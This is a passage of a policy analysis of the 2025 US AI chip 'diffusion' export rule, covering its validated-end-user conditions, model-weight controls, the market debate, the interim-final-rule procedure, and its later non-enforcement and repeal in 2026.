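- show that it no longer depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment;
- meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data;
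- give BIS a list of its current and potential customers;
- explain how it could prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

The rule is inconsistent about whether the Emirati government would also have to sign something. Under one provision, Washington "may" seek assurances before it grants national status, but the guidelines attached to the rule require an arrangement between the two governments. An applicant would have been wise to assume that the arrangement was necessary.

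Microsoft could instead build the site as a universal VEU. The 100,000 chips could make up at most 7 percent of its total computing power, so it would need the equivalent of about 1.43 million H100s worldwide (100,000 ÷ 0.07). It would also have to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre. G42 could not operate the chips on Microsoft's behalf, because the operator also needed universal status, which only companies from the United States and the close partners could get.

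CSIS judged the UAE well placed to use the national route because it had already negotiated over G42. Under both kinds of VEU status, however, the owner would need BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's computing threshold at the site.

### The control on model weights

That threshold is a total of 10²⁶ operations, or calculations, used to train a model. The 100,000-chip site would reach the threshold in about 12 days at its full theoretical speed, though real training runs are slower. CSIS estimated that the leading models of the previous generation, such as GPT-4, used around 10²⁵ operations.

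The rule requires a licence to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published the weights, if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would presume denial for recipients based outside the United States and the close partners. Companies based in the United States or a close partner could store weights in any country not under embargo if they met security conditions, such as keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave. Customers anywhere could still use the models over the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that this was the first US export control on the weights of advanced closed models.

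BIS chose training computation as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because a lower one would have achieved little. Weights below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected models above the limit to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

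The rule exempted open models of any size. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal weights when better ones were free. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.

Glueck thought it absurd that the government would closely guard a model's weights but stop once the developer published them. BIS replied in the final rule that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", and that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models. This judgement applied to the models of early 2025, and BIS said it would keep watching the risks. CSIS worried that the rule might push other countries towards open models, where Chinese developers were strong, because the control also covered closed models that foreign developers trained on American-designed chips, and they could easily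 escape it by publishing the weights.

### What changed after the December draft

The draft that Glueck described already contained country quotas, a list of favoured countries, a higher limit for validated end users (VEUs), and a control on AI models that exempted open ones. He called the VEU limit "embarrassingly low" but gave no figures, so readers cannot tell from his post whether officials changed the numbers in the last weeks.

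Glueck named 20 favoured countries besides the United States. The final rule includes 18 of them, omits Poland and Switzerland, and adds no others.

BIS did not explain this in the rule. It said only, in general terms, that a favoured country's government had to have measures against diversion and that its business environment had to encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. CSIS suggested that Switzerland's neutrality counted against it, and that Washington saw some friendly countries in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. Both are plausible reasons for leaving a country out, but they don't explain why the drafters had included these two in December, when Switzerland was just as neutral.

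### The argument over lost markets

Glueck's main objection was that the quotas would give China the market in the rest of the world. He argued that they made sense only if buyers had no other supplier. AI chips work in large groups, so a buyer who could not get enough of Nvidia's could get the same computing power from a larger number of weaker ones. He expected Beijing to subsidise Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent in the roughly 140 countries outside the favoured list, as he said it had done with telecoms in Africa.

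He was right that numbers can make up for quality, and BIS had relied on the same fact when it wrote the 2023 density test. But China would have needed many spare chips. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed at home, according to The Wire China. Even if each had matched an H100, the whole year's output would have filled the caps of only four countries. The Trump administration had withdrawn the diffusion rule a month earlier, so Lutnick was not trying to defend it. CSIS, which criticized the rule, also thought Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

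David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later complained that Biden's regulations were "predicated on the assumption that China couldn't produce enough chips for export." The diffusion rule did depend on that assumption. Lutnick's figure supports it for 2025 but is weaker evidence for 2027, when the same country caps would still have applied. BIS planned annual reviews only for limits in later years, so if Chinese chips had reached foreign markets sooner, officials would have had to amend the rule or double caps one government at a time.

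Horowitz weighed diversion against lost markets, but he described losing markets to Chinese companies only as a possibility, telling The Wire China that they "could theoretically fill in" the gaps that restrictions left.

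## Issuing an interim final rule a week before the change of administration

When Glueck published his attack on the draft on 19 December 2024, the Biden administration had 32 days left. It could publish the draft as a proposal for comment, issue it as an interim final rule, or leave it to the Trump administration. It chose the interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect at once and invites comments afterwards.

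BIS explained in the text why the law allowed it to issue an interim final rule, but not why it preferred this to the alternatives. Officials gave those reasons separately, to reporters and at CSIS.

### What each option would have cost

A proposed rule has no legal force, so BIS would still have had to collect comments, revise the text and publish a final version. If it had published the draft on 19 December and allowed 60 days, comments would have closed on 17 February, four weeks after the inauguration. Trump's appointees would then have decided whether to issue a final rule, and if they had done nothing, the rule would never have taken effect. Foreign buyers would also have seen the planned caps months before they applied, which would have given them a reason to stock up.

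On the other hand, officials would have heard objections before the rule bound anyone. Cloud companies could have shown which of their plans broke the 7 percent limit, and governments outside the group of close partners could have argued to be included. Opponents would also have found it harder to dismiss the rule as something imposed at the last minute.

Leaving a draft behind would have given the outgoing officials the least influence. The new administration would have had the most freedom, since it could have taken the parts it liked without repealing anything. But it would have started work on a text of more than 200 pages before most of its people were in their jobs.

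Under the interim final rule, worldwide licensing would begin in May unless the new administration acted to prevent it.

Officials were partly responsible for the shortage of time. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had spent the past year studying further controls with other departments and the intelligence agencies. If it had proposed a rule in September 2024, it would have had time to take comments and issue a final rule before the inauguration. But officials were still arguing about a cap for the Gulf in mid-October, so they probably had no worldwide scheme to propose in September.

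### Why BIS could skip prior comment

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before putting it into effect. An agency that wants to skip these steps usually has to show good cause, such as an emergency. BIS did not have to show good cause for the diffusion rule because Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which it cited in the rule, exempts its export rules from all three requirements.

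BIS had used this form before, issuing its October 2022 controls on China as an interim final rule. Those controls were aimed at an adversary, but BIS now used the same shortcut to regulate sales to almost every country, including many that had never needed a licence for these chips.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyse how a rule will affect small businesses, but only if they must first publish a proposal. The exemption meant BIS did not have to publish one, so it prepared no such analysis.

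Section 1762 also exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a company had little prospect of overturning the rule in court on the grounds that nobody had consulted it. Congress could still cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which gives it 60 days to use special procedures against a new rule. Republicans controlled both chambers, but Congress never used this power against the diffusion rule. The exemption that let Biden's officials issue the rule without prior comment would also let Trump's officials repeal it that way, which was easier than going through Congress.

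### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | Public inspection of the text, according to BIS |
| 12 January | Raimondo and Sullivan brief reporters by telephone |
| 13 January | Release; the rule takes legal effect |
| 15 January | Publication in the Federal Register; online public briefing |
| 20 January | Inauguration of Donald Trump |
| 15 May | Companies must start to comply; comments due |
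| 15 January 2026 | Companies must comply with three remaining provisions |

The public inspection date of 10 January is doubtful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote in its announcement of the public briefing that the Office of the Federal Register had posted the rule for inspection that day, a Friday. But in the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), the link to the inspection copy contains a time stamp from the morning of Monday 13 January, which fits the release and the legal effective date better. The announcement may have been written for a Friday release that was delayed. Estevez said at CSIS that two snow days and a presidential funeral had got in the way of the bureau's last rules.

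The rule's docket number, 250107-0007, suggests that Commerce logged the text on 7 January, which would have left officials little time to make changes after Oracle's last public complaint. In early January Oracle reported that the draft gave companies 60 days to comply, but the final rule gave them 120 days from publication. Oracle may have been working from an older draft. BIS did not explain why it had doubled the period or say whether industry's objections influenced the change.

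The Senate confirmed the new administration's Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 18 February and Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, on 13 March. The 120-day period gave Kessler about two months to decide what to do about a worldwide licensing system. Sixty days from publication would have ended on 16 March, three days after his confirmation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the delay by citing the Export Control Reform Act, which says export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and adaptable to changing circumstances. Because the rule placed new worldwide requirements on a fast-growing industry, BIS wanted to give companies time to study it and comment before they had to comply. This was close to an ordinary comment period, except that the rule was already law.

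BIS said it would count chip exports towards each country's allocation from 13 January, the rule's effective date, although the licensing requirement did not start until May. A buyer in Malaysia could still order chips without a licence until then, but a large order would use up the country's allocation until the end of 2027. This reduced the incentive to stock up, though only for buyers who expected the rule to survive. Shipments already on their way on 15 May fell under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June.

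### The officials' reasons for acting in January

The diffusion rule was one of several that BIS issued in the administration's last days. On 14 January Estevez said at CSIS that one rule had come out the day before and another that morning, and that two more would follow the next day. Brett Fortnam of the trade publication *Inside U.S. Trade* asked him why there was such a rush, and whether officials feared that the next administration would drop the rules or take too long over them.

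Estevez answered only the second part. He said that transitions are hard, and that new officials have to learn how to get into the building and whom to ask about issuing a rule. "You can lose months to achieve the outcome," he said. He had "a lot of stuff teed up" and wanted to leave his successor no unfinished business that needed immediate attention. Gregory Allen, the CSIS researcher interviewing him, added that it had taken more than three weeks to get an email address when he joined the Defense Department's AI centre.

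Leaving a clean desk is a good reason to finish rules that both parties want, and Estevez said that most of the January rules had bipartisan support. But he called the diffusion rule "a massive rule" and said the 120 days would give the new team plenty of time to adjust it if it wanted to. That is hard to reconcile with leaving a clean desk, because the rule left his successor a large decision with a deadline.

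It is also unclear how well the outgoing officials knew what the new team wanted. Estevez had not spoken to the official transition team, though it was talking to career staff at Commerce. He had spoken to people he was "pretty sure" would get important jobs, and said many of them could not yet tell how things would work out. Raimondo had talked to Lutnick several times. Estevez did not say whether the diffusion rule came up in any of these conversations.

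An unnamed senior official gave a more urgent reason, saying that the United States was in a "critical window". On this view, waiting for a new team to draft its own rule would have let chips pile up abroad in the months when they mattered most. The compliance date weakens this argument, because exporters did not need the new licences for another four months, and a proposal followed by a quick final rule might have started licensing almost as soon. The interim final rule did make it more likely that licensing would start at all, because that no longer depended on the new administration choosing to issue a rule.

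Sullivan may have overestimated how much of this work would last. In January 2026 he told The Verge that he had not expected export controls to be rolled back. He was talking about chip controls on China in general, so the remark does not show what he expected for the diffusion rule.

### Did officials consult the industry?

Oracle complained that the administration had written the rule without industry's input. On the day of release, Nvidia said it was "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Both companies stood to lose sales, so they had a reason to attack the procedure as well as the content. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which is less likely to have had a commercial motive, also complained about the lack of consultation. Its leaders had spent 2024 demanding tighter control of what G42 could get.

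The rule contains little that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use to answer them. In its account of the policy review, BIS lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence community. It also mentions "technical experts" who advised on the best means of control, but does not say whether any of them worked for chip or cloud companies. The account describes a thorough process inside the government, but nothing in it shows that officials asked any company about country caps, the 7 percent limit or the list of close partners.

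Estevez said at CSIS that he had learned from chipmakers and AI developers, but he was explaining the October 2023 rule. Later in the talk he said of companies that lobby against his rules, "I talk to those companies all the time. They know where I stand." This shows that Nvidia and Oracle could reach him, but not that he asked for their views on this draft or gave them a say in it.

Companies had at least some opportunity to influence the rule. BIS had asked them in 2023 for ideas about preventing diversion, and by December 2024 Oracle had seen enough of the draft to criticise it in detail, so officials could read its criticism before they finished. But a company that learns of a rule from a leak cannot be sure which version it has, and companies without good contacts in Washington may learn nothing. The critics were therefore probably right that there was no open consultation on the actual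 scheme. Their stronger suggestion, that officials wrote it without knowing what the industry thought, is less convincing.

Nvidia's point about legislative review is even weaker. Congress had authorized BIS to issue export rules without first proposing them or waiting for a congressional vote, and Congress kept the power to cancel those rules afterwards.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Under the new administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies before the decision. The public comment period was still open when BIS made the announcement,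 and the bureau had received 67 comments by the time it closed.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. According to one version of the press release, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and according to another it had "initiated" one. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the rescission should have gone to Congress for review. Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

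GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) accepted that there was no finished rescission to review, since the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. But GAO found that a blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before acting on it. Commerce had argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion.

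Meanwhile the replacement had stalled. BIS said in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it would rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and set up a more streamlined system (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). It sent a draft to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026. When it became known in March that Commerce was again considering global licensing for AI chips, the department denied that it was reviving the diffusion rule. It withdrew the draft on 13 March. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, that the government gave no reason. Freifeld called the withdrawal the latest backpedalling in the effort to replace Biden's framework.

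The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which stated that nobody had ever enforced the diffusion rule. This was also an interim final rule, and it took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

The new rule has no country caps, but it returns to two problems that worried officials in 2024, chip diversion and remote access to computing power. It requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers diversion risks, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. It also requires a licence for chips going into a data centre that will provide companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than 12,000,000 TPP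 of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. The Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of broad chip controls in 2022.

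Some of the Biden rule is still in force. BIS removed the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. If Biden's officials had only proposed the rule or left it unpublished, their successors would have had to write those provisions into the regulations.
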